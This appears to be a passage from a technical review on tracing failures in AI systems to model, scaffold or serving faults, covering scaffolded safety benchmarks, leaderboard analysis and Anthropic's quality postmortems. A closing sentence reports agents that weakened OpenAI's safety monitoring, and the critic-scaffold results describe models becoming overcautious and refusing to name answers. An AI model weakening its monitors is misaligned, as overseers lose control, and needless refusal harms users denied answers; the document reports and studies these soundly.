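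In and colleagues conclude from the scores that language models are good at this task and that earlier benchmarks made them look bad. The claim about earlier benchmarks is partly right, since GPT-5 did much worse when the Who&When label was uncertain. But MP-Bench changed the transcripts, the scoring, the models and the number of readings all at once. Scoring the same answers both ways would show how much of the improvement comes from the scoring. The paper also doesn't report how well one expert would score against the other two, so it is hard to know how good 0.58 is.

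The experts may also have disagreed about the quality of an action rather than whether it caused the failure. The paper describes the marked steps as causes of the failure, but the experts were instructed to judge whether each action was correct or incorrect. An action can be poor without causing the failure, such as a search that wastes ten minutes before the agent finds the right page. One expert may mark it and another may not, even if they agree about why the run failed. Some disagreement may also come from experts overlooking steps, since the long transcripts averaged 33 steps.

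Other annotators have agreed more often on a narrower task. Luan and colleagues had three people practise together on examples, then choose the earliest step in each failure that a developer could act on. All three chose the same step in 74% of the failures. This suggests that much of the disagreement in MP-Bench comes from the experts' different standards for correct work. However, the result isn't directly comparable with MP-Bench, because choosing one step leaves less room for disagreement than marking every bad one, and practising together may have taught the annotators a shared convention.

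Some failures do have several causes, as the corrections that worked separately in Ma and colleagues' experiments show. MP-Bench contains most of what a researcher would need to test whether two experts had each found a cause, because each expert wrote down what the agent should have done. The researcher could put one expert's suggested action into the run, let the system continue many times, and repeat this with the other expert's suggestion and with the original action. If both suggestions raised the success rate, both experts would have found a cause. If only one did, the other expert had probably noticed poor work that didn't affect the result, or had suggested a correction that the agents couldn't use.

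## Separating the model from its scaffold in safety tests

An agent's failure can also come from its scaffold, the program around the language model that splits tasks, calls tools and passes messages. Safety tests often leave the scaffold out and run a component test, in which the tester sends a question straight to the model and scores the reply. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much the scores change when the same models answer the same questions inside a scaffold.

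### Six models, four benchmarks and three scaffolds

The models, all in their February 2026 versions, were Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2. The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the model should then say that nobody can tell.
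- TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, mix dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The model should refuse only the dangerous ones.
- The sycophancy questions come from users who reveal their own views. The model passes if it doesn't choose the answer that would please the user.

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons and calls tools in a loop. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, which the model may then revise once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, and a separate call to the model (a worker) answers each one. A final call (the reducer) combines their answers.

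Gringras removed faulty records, including all of Gemini's sycophancy answers, which an older Gemini model had written. That left 60,112 scored answers. Of the direct answers, 75.9% were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

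The changes for ReAct and the critic scaffold both fell within the 2-point margin that the study had set in advance. The ReAct result is not surprising, because this version offered only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question itself. In about three quarters of the runs the model called no tool, so the scaffold queried it only once, much as in direct use. The critic scaffold changed the answers, but its effects on different benchmarks nearly cancelled out. The table gives the change from direct use in percentage points, for questions that a model answered both directly and through the scaffold.

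| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

The critic's loss on BBQ came from questions whose passages contained the answer. Accuracy on these fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the others rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic, which was instructed to look for bias, probably made the models too reluctant to name anyone. In a follow-up experiment, strong instructions to check for bias raised the share of "can't tell" answers from 9.4% to 31.6% on questions that had a clear answer. Weak instructions with the same number of calls changed total BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The benchmark counts this excessive caution as a loss of safety, even though the model said nothing prejudiced.

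### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. Suppose a BBQ passage mentions an argument between a nurse and a plumber, and the question asks who started it. The options are the nurse, the plumber, and "can't be determined". The model splits this into sub-questions, one of which is "Who started the argument?" A worker receives this sub-question without the "can't be determined" option, and possibly without the passage, and guesses the plumber. The reducer has the full question and all the options, but it also has the worker's guess and may accept it.

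To find out where the options went, Gringras recorded every call in 150 map-reduce runs. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step and in 75 of the 150 inputs to the reducer. They appeared in none of the first workers' 150 inputs, 3 of the second workers' 148 and 5 of the third workers' 125. (Some of the questions had no options to lose.)

The trace shows where the information disappeared, but not whether its absence caused the wrong answers. To find out, Gringras ran a substitution test that added the options to every worker's prompt. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions.

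| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together the models lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce and regained 103 of them, or about 60%. The missing options were therefore probably the main cause of the loss on these two benchmarks, though not for Llama. However, the new prompts also told the workers to take the options into account, and that instruction may have helped by itself.

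Longer reasoning doesn't explain the loss under map-reduce. When Gringras asked five models to reason step by step with the options still in view, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered the same models' scores by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions.

Not every map-reduce scaffold has this fault. The version in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, gives each worker the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, it lost 4 points, while Gringras's version lost 28. The exact figures are uncertain with so few questions, but the gap is large. A developer who sees a bad result for map-reduce should first check what the workers receive.

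### Multiple-choice and open questions

Removing the answer options from a multiple-choice question makes it open-ended, and models may answer it differently. Gringras tested this separately by asking five models 220 questions in both forms.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
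| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models did better on general knowledge questions when they could see the answer options, perhaps because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. On sycophancy questions, the options include the answer that would please the user, which may make the model more likely to choose it.

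The question format even changed which model looked safest on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the best score on multiple-choice questions (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus), while Opus had the best score on open questions (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

Some of these differences may come from the scoring. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open ones. If the judge was lenient, the open answers would look safer than they were. Another language model checked 30 open BBQ answers and found no leniency, but the largest difference appeared on a different benchmark. To confirm that the judge wasn't lenient, people would have to rescore the open answers without knowing which model wrote them.

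Scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA rose with open questions but fell with map-reduce. Removing the answer options can therefore explain the loss only if something else in the scaffold made it harmful. In the open test, the model saw the whole question and could answer in its own words, whereas a map-reduce worker saw only a fragment, and the reducer had to fit the worker's free answer to a fixed list. The most likely cause is this mismatch, an interaction effect between the scaffold and the test format. Combining several answers did no harm by itself. When three workers each received the full multiple-choice question, the models gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100, the same number as in direct use.

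People seldom end a request to an assistant with a list of lettered options, so much of the 7.3-point loss might not occur in ordinary use. But a step that drops the options could also drop a patient's allergy or an instruction not to email a client. The system also actually gave the wrong answers. On BBQ questions without a clear answer, DeepSeek made a biased choice 2.7% of the time in direct use and 28.9% under map-reduce. The benchmark shows that this scaffold loses information, but an operator can't use it to determine how often the loss would harm their own users.

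### Failures created by the scoring program

Some of the apparent failures were scoring errors. When Gringras tested scaffolds from three popular frameworks, the scoring program looked for a single capital letter in each answer, so it counted "I can determine that..." as a choice of option I. This error made two of the frameworks appear to differ by 48 points on factual questions about AI. When the program was corrected to accept only letters that were real options, the difference was 15 points.

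In the same trial, the program left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so none of the four models ever chose "unknown" in any framework. The result looked like strong evidence that the frameworks made models more biased. Gringras found both faults by reading the prompts and answers, and remarks that each false result had a plausible explanation. More questions or a better statistical test would not have exposed either fault.

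Unreadable answers also make it harder to separate the model from its scaffold. The main study counted unreadable multiple-choice answers as unsafe because an operator can't use them. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus's answers were unreadable. Its multiple-choice score fell by 14.7 points with these answers included and by 10.7 points without them. Both numbers are useful, but only the smaller one measures what the model chose.

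An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by searching for keywords. When Gringras replaced the search with a language-model judge, four of five exploratory findings disappeared, reversed or became weaker.

### How variance decomposition works

Variance decomposition splits the differences among scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the pairing of the two. In this invented example, two models each run in two scaffolds.

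| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Each score is a sum of four terms:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

Each model's effect, its average minus the overall average, is zero. The scaffold effects are also zero. The interaction is what remains, +10 or −10 in each cell. To get each term's share of the variation, we square its values and add them up over the four cells. The interaction contributes 4 × 10² = 400, which is all of the variation. A buyer who saw only the averages would conclude that neither choice matters, but picking the wrong pair loses 20 points.

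Gringras applied the same method to the 60,112 answers. The benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance, the model 1.5% and the scaffold 0.5%. The interaction between model and scaffold explained another 0.5%, and the interaction between scaffold and benchmark 1.5%. Most of the remaining variance was between individual answers to different questions.

The scaffold's 0.5% share of the variance and the 7.3-point loss describe the same result. The share is small because individual answers vary a great deal, each being either safe or unsafe. With 73.7% of all answers safe, their variance is 0.737 × 0.263 = 0.194. The variance of the four scaffold averages is about 0.0009, roughly 0.5% of that. Even if map-reduce had made 20 answers in every 100 unsafe, the scaffold's share would have stayed below 4%. An operator should therefore look at the change in points and ignore the share.

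The comparison with the benchmark's 15.1% is also less meaningful than it seems. Direct answers were safe 90.8% of the time on BBQ and 33.8% on the sycophancy questions, mostly because the two tests measure different things. That difference is weak evidence of whether an operator should worry about the scaffold.

### Opposite changes on the same sycophancy questions

The sycophancy results under map-reduce resemble the invented table. The average over five models hardly changed, but two of them changed a lot, in opposite directions.

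| Answers that resisted the user's view | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

If we decompose only the four scores of Opus and Llama, the model accounts for 56% of the variation, the interaction between model and scaffold for 44%, and the scaffold for about 0.1%. Opus is 38 points better than Llama in direct use, but under map-reduce the difference is 2.4 points. A buyer who paid more for Opus because of its direct score would therefore gain almost nothing on this measure when using map-reduce.

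One possible reason is what each model writes in its sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in the sub-questions for 50.4% of the items, and Llama did so for 25.8%. When Llama left them out, the final answer resisted the user's view 35.8% of the time, possibly because its workers had answered a neutral question. When Llama included them, the figure was 12.4%, close to its direct score. Opus had a similar gap, with 46.0% when it left them out and 18.7% when it included them.

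This is only a correlation, because the items where a model mentions politics may be harder in other ways. The reducer also sees the user's views in every case. A substitution test could settle whether the sub-questions cause the sycophancy, by giving Llama's sub-questions to Opus's workers and Opus's sub-questions to Llama's workers, then checking whether the sycophancy moves with the sub-questions.

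### A tested model that helped build the test

Gringras built the testing program mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models in the study, so the prompts may suit Opus and the rules for reading answers may fit its style. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions.

Without Opus, the loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, still far too large to be due to chance. The small losses under ReAct and the critic scaffold are no longer statistically significant. Opus also had the largest overall loss under map-reduce, 15.5 points, which simple favouritism wouldn't produce. But if the program favoured Opus only in direct use, it would have inflated Opus's starting score and exaggerated the loss. The comparison between Opus and Llama needs both models, so leaving out Opus can't resolve that doubt. To resolve it, someone would have to repeat the study with a program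 built with the help of a different model, and the code is public.

The scaffolds were also simple ones that Gringras wrote for the study. They had no web search, document retrieval or long-term memory, so the small effect of ReAct may not hold for agents that use such tools. Each scaffold came with its own prompts, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the structure from that of the wording.

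### Coding agents on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards contain far more combinations of model and scaffold than one researcher could run, but nobody planned which combinations to include. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. In his statistical model, the probability p that a run completes a task depends on four terms:

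log(p / (1 − p)) = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty of the task

Across all 166 runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the particular combination of the two for 9%. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If a company submits one model in its own scaffold and does well, the result can't show whether the model or the scaffold was responsible. The statistical method still assigns a share to each, but mostly according to its built-in assumptions.

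Bulut then kept only the runs in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. This left 35 runs, with 10 models and 10 scaffolds. The model's share rose to 81%, the scaffold's fell to 14% and the pair's to 5%. With so few runs, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%, a range that includes the original 38%. On a second leaderboard, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has many more crossed combinations, the shares were 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold and 4% for the pair. The scaffold's range was narrower there, from 4% to 14%.

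Better crossing explains only part of the change on SWE-bench. The scaffold's variance fell modestly, from 1.19 to 0.85, while the model's tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11. Confusing models with scaffolds would move variance from one to the other, but it wouldn't double the total. The smaller set evidently contains models of more unequal ability, which reduces the scaffold's share of the variance. A share measured on one leaderboard therefore can't be assumed to apply to a company choosing between two models of similar strength.

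*Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) had divided ability between model and scaffold, without a term for how a particular pair works together. Bulut's tests reject this simpler version on both leaderboards, though its error is small on average. The error can be large in particular cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o completed only 26% of the tasks in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

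The pair term also includes differences unrelated to how well a model suits a scaffold, such as a newer scaffold version, more attempts, or luck. Bulut found two runs whose files marked nearly every task as failed although their reported scores were 69.6% and 52.8%. Including them would have made the variance of the pair term more than five times as large. Development teams also choose their models and scaffolds together, so none of these shares measures a causal effect.

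Such hidden differences may explain why estimates of the scaffold's influence vary so much. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench leaderboards the same model's score varies by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in the same three scaffolds and found differences of 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points. Those models completed most of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling, the weakest of the three models, completed 21 in one scaffold and 32 in another.

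### Every model in every scaffold

A balanced experiment avoids the gaps in a leaderboard. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open models in each of five scaffolds, which they call harnesses. Every pair attempted the same 107 medical tasks three times, for 8,025 runs in all. All the scaffolds had the same time limit and model-serving software. The table gives the shares of the variance in average scores for the four types of task.

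| | Clinical calculations | Finding facts in long records | Data workflows | Hospital websites | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| Scaffold | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Interaction | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Repeated runs | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |

These shares are much larger than Gringras's, partly because they describe averages over many tasks, which vary much less than single answers.

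The published interaction shares include some chance variation, which the repeated runs make it possible to separate out. An average of three runs still varies by chance, and the formula counts that variation as interaction. With five models, five scaffolds and three runs, the expected amount is 16/50 of the share for repeated runs. That is about 6 of the 12 percentage points of interaction on average, and nearly 13 of the 14 for data workflows. The real interaction is therefore probably about half the published figure on average, and the data workflows provide almost no evidence of interaction.

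On the hospital websites, the scaffold's effect depended on the model. GPT-OSS-120B completed none of the tasks in the Codex scaffold and 26% in Claude Code, while Qwen3.6 did almost equally well in both, completing 42% in Codex and 47% in Claude Code.

Low scores often meant that the agent had not delivered an answer. On clinical calculations and long records, the same model's answer rate differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds. On questions that a model had answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Scores also depended on how the tester collected answers. For long records, 17% of the answers appeared only in the agent's final message, not in the file where they belonged. Counting only the files would have lowered one model's scores from 55–71% to 20–43% and changed the ranking of the scaffolds.

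A scaffold has parts that an auditor can test separately. The Hermes scaffold made models search for a tool before using it. When Wang, Zhao and Ding turned that feature off, Qwen's score on 12 website tasks rose from 17% to 50%. Comparing whole scaffolds would have shown that Hermes did badly with Qwen, but not which setting to change.

### More tasks or more scaffolds

The interaction between model and scaffold can count as a finding or as noise, depending on what the tester wants to know. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank the systems they test, on a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models alone, because another scaffold might have put the models in a different order.

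An operator who wants to know whether its assistant is safe can therefore test that one pairing of model and scaffold on many tasks. Someone who wants to attribute a failure to the model needs to run it in several scaffolds, and extra tasks are a poor substitute. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks with only two scaffolds, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

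## Deployed assistants whose answers got worse

In an experiment, the tester decides when to change the model or the scaffold. Once an assistant is deployed, its developer may change several parts in the same week, and the questions users ask change from day to day. Finding the cause of a failure then depends largely on records of what changed, when the answers got worse and which users noticed.

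In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was giving worse answers. The company's unusually detailed report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), attributes the decline entirely to faults in the software and servers that run the model.

### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. A router sends each request to a server. The server calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one. All three steps went wrong at about the same time. (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in the table, are Claude models of increasing size.)

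| | Routing | Corrupted output | Token selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| What went wrong | Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Unsuitable tokens sometimes got high probabilities | The search for the likeliest tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones |
| Models affected | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
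| Repair | New routing rules from 4 September | Rollback, complete by 2 September | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one misrouted message. The share of requests affected peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

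Once the router had sent a request to the wrong server, it usually sent the follow-up messages there too. One person could keep getting poor answers while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. The fault lay in how the router matched requests to servers, so testing each kind of server on the requests it was meant for would not have revealed it.

Anthropic found the faults one at a time. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a notice in which the company blamed poor answers from Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August on a new version of its serving software, which it said it had rolled back. The dates match the corrupted output, which continued on Sonnet 4 until 2 September. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed the routing and token-selection faults as resolved. Three days later, the company added that the token-selection fault also affected Opus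 3 and was still active there. An auditor who finds a fault in one model's service should check every other service that runs the same code.

### The fault behind the workaround

The token-selection fault was the hardest to isolate. The sampling program keeps the most probable tokens and picks one of them at random. Finding the most probable tokens takes time because many TPU chips share the calculation, so Anthropic used a fast approximate method.

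In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared. Claude calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates code for the chip, made some steps run in a more precise 32-bit format. For example, 0.4010 and 0.4005 round to the same number in the 16-bit format but not in the 32-bit one. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable one. The engineers added a workaround.

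In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had accidentally been hiding a separate fault in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong tokens when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together. As in the captioning system, a sensible repair to one part made the final result worse.

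The failure required both the fault in the approximate method and the removal of the workaround. Anthropic first restored the old code, which was the quickest way to help users, and later switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault came and went depending on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. They eventually wrote a short program that triggered it on a TPU. Anthropic reports that the same program gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so running it on both was a substitution test of the chip and its compiler. The engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, so it is uncertain whether that model had it, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution.

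Anthropic explains less about how it isolated the other two faults, though it credits users' detailed reports. The output corruption was visible in some English answers, which contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed measurements, and tries them on a small share of traffic first. These checks missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may miss it. The scores also vary from run to run, and Anthropic did not continuously run its quality tests on the live system, where the routing fault was.

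The routing fault would have been hard to detect at first. Suppose Claude normally passes 80% of a test but only 40% when the router sends the questions to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.32 percentage points. For a drop that small to be twice its standard error, the tester would need about 125,000 questions before the change and as many after it. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 6.4 points, and about 350 questions each time would be enough.

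A test for a single symptom can be much smaller. Anthropic, for example, has since added a check for unexpected characters. A model that is working correctly almost never puts Thai characters in an English answer, so a handful of cases is enough to suspect a fault.

Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The complaints they received were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change to the traffic.

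The corrupted output and the token-selection fault did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. A customer could therefore have gathered evidence that the model itself was not at fault by sending the same questions to Sonnet 4 through Anthropic and through Bedrock. The faults were so intermittent, however, that this comparison would have required a great many questions.

### Three changes to the program around Claude

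In April 2026 Anthropic published a second account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the causes were three changes to the scaffold in Claude Code and two related products. The company quickly ruled out its API, the interface developers use to call the model directly, after confirming that it was working normally.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
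| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Claude thought less before answering |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Lower cost when a user returned | The deletion repeated at every turn |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter output | Coding quality fell |

The first change worked as designed. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, so Anthropic restored the higher setting. An auditor looking only for programming errors would have missed this cause of the worse answers.

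The second change was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made earlier edits. Users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself, and some also said they were reaching their usage limits sooner. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because requests with missing reasoning no longer matched the stored copies that reduce the computation needed for repeated requests.

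The bug had passed code reviews, tests of individual parts and end-to-end tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tried the public version could miss it. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The lower effort setting also applied from 26 March to 7 April, so someone who found Claude careless on 1 April might have been affected by either problem or both.

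Anthropic isolated the third cause by removing lines from the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The faulty instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final answer. It had passed several weeks of testing, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the instruction did harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing one line while keeping the others measures its effect alongside them, but not whether it would have done harm alone.

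Faults that produce error messages are easier to notice. In January 2026, a configuration mismatch between servers sent too much traffic to some of them. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), users saw more errors for about two hours in total. The 2025 routing fault, which made answers worse but didn't stop the assistant from answering, lasted a month.

### The index rebuild

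The assistant whose answers got worse for eleven days after an index rebuild is another example of a decline that went unnoticed at first. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing material, fell from 0.82 to 0.59, according to Paul and Nandy's slides for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference. They use the case to motivate their work and do not link it to any of the 150 incident reports they analysed, so it is best treated as an illustration rather than a reported incident.

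The mechanism is realistic, though. The rebuild changed how the system normalised its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the texts. Normalising scales every list to the same magnitude, so the retriever compares only what the texts are about. Suppose the right passage scores 0.9 for a question and an irrelevant one scores 0.4. If the rebuilt index skips normalisation and the irrelevant passage's numbers are three times as large, that passage scores 1.2 and ranks first.

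A format check would not catch such a rebuild, because each list still contains as many numbers as before. Paul and Nandy credit one of their remedies, typed interfaces, with reducing boundary failures by 92%, but it checks this kind of format, so it probably would not have helped here. The operator could confirm the cause by restoring the old index, leaving everything else unchanged and asking the same questions again.

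In Anthropic's cases, the misrouted requests and the deleted reasoning were faults at the boundaries between components, but the approximate method for selecting tokens returned wrong results by itself. That failure contradicts Paul and Nandy's conclusion that compound systems fail only at these boundaries.

### Grading errors at Adobe

An operator can catch more silent declines by regularly checking a sample of real answers. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Adobe does this for an assistant it released to customers in June 2024. The assistant answers marketers' questions from product documentation and looks up their company's data. Adobe grades the assistant's errors on three levels.

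| Severity | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0 | The answer looks right but is wrong |
| 1 | The answer looks wrong, and rephrasing the question doesn't help |
| 2 | The answer looks wrong, but the user can get a correct one by rephrasing |

Severity 0 errors are the worst because the user has no reason to doubt the answer, and Adobe aims to keep them below 5%. The severity level does not identify the component at fault, because a retriever that finds nothing may lead to either an error message (severity 1) or an invented answer (severity 0).

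Annotators answer a series of narrower questions instead of choosing the level directly, because whether an answer looks wrong depends on who is reading it. A decision tree combines their judgements with decisions the assistant made. Experts settle disagreements. Adobe also uses this framework to calculate error rates for individual components, so that each team knows what to improve. Maharaj and colleagues do not publish those rates or test how often correcting the component marked as faulty would have corrected the answer.

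Annotators can't read every conversation, so Adobe selects a sample that resembles the whole. A language model converts each question and its answer into a list of numbers, φ. The selection program then chooses k of the N exchanges and gives them weights w that make this quantity as small as possible:

‖ sum of w_i φ_i over the sample − sum of φ_i over all N ‖²

In Adobe's test, 450 exchanges chosen this way estimated the share of each error category as accurately as 640 chosen at random. That result combines all the categories, so the reduction in sample size may be smaller for severity 0, where wrong answers look like right ones. A fault that affected 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault did at first, would appear in only three or four of 450 typical exchanges.

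Adobe's experts also try to make the assistant fail, then record what went wrong. The causes include the retriever missing the right passage, the model making something up, and gaps in the documentation, which software changes can't fix.

Before launching a new component, Adobe puts it into the full assistant and runs the assistant on stored customer questions that no team used during development. Annotators compare the answers with those of the current version. This substitution test is slow and expensive, but Maharaj and colleagues consider it worthwhile because a gain in one component's accuracy is hard to translate into fewer wrong answers for customers.

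### What records can show without an experiment

Without such a test, component error rates can lead developers to make the wrong repair. In an invented example, annotators check 1,000 answers from an assistant and record whether the retriever made a mistake on each one. The table gives the number of wrong final answers.

| | Retriever made a mistake | Retriever was right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 48 of 160 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
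| Easy questions | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 19 of 760 (2.5%) |
| All questions | 49 of 200 (24.5%) | 31 of 800 (3.9%) |

Overall, wrong answers are about six times as common when the retriever makes a mistake. But among questions of the same difficulty, they are equally common with or without a retrieval mistake, so a better retriever would probably change little. Hard questions make both the retriever and the model more likely to fail. An auditor can adjust for difficulty if somebody recorded it, but not for every difference between questions that might matter.

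Records are more informative when a component changes on a known date. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had gone from reading files before acting to editing them sooner, as reported by LeadDev. According to InfoQ (2026), the symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, although that account does not confirm all her claims. Her analysis is good evidence that Claude Code's behaviour changed, but either lower reasoning effort or deleted reasoning could have made it edit too soon.

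The dates offer a way to separate them. The lower effort setting applied by default to all sessions from 4 March, while the deletion bug began on 26 March and affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. If E is the share of edits Claude made without first reading the file, the effect of the bug is roughly

(E idle, after − E idle, before) − (E other, after − E other, before)

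where "before" means 4 to 25 March and "after" means 26 March to 6 April. The effort setting was the same in both periods, so its effect should largely cancel out. The estimate would be wrong if people returning from a break also started bringing Claude harder work in late March.

An outsider can make this comparison only after the developer reveals what it changed and when. EU law requires companies to report some serious incidents, but much of this detail becomes public only if the company chooses to publish it. Sometimes the developer does not know the cause either. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for agents that had weakened its safety monitoring.

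## The EU AI Act when components come from different suppliers

When a high-risk AI system causes a serious incident, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) makes the system's provider responsible for investigating it, even if other companies supplied most of the parts. The provider is usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the EU has postponed many of the duties described here.

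The Act treats AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies build it into many systems. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which provides both the model GPT and the system ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which provides Copilot, a system that uses OpenAI's model. A face detector in a kiosk does only one task, so it is a component but not a general-purpose model.

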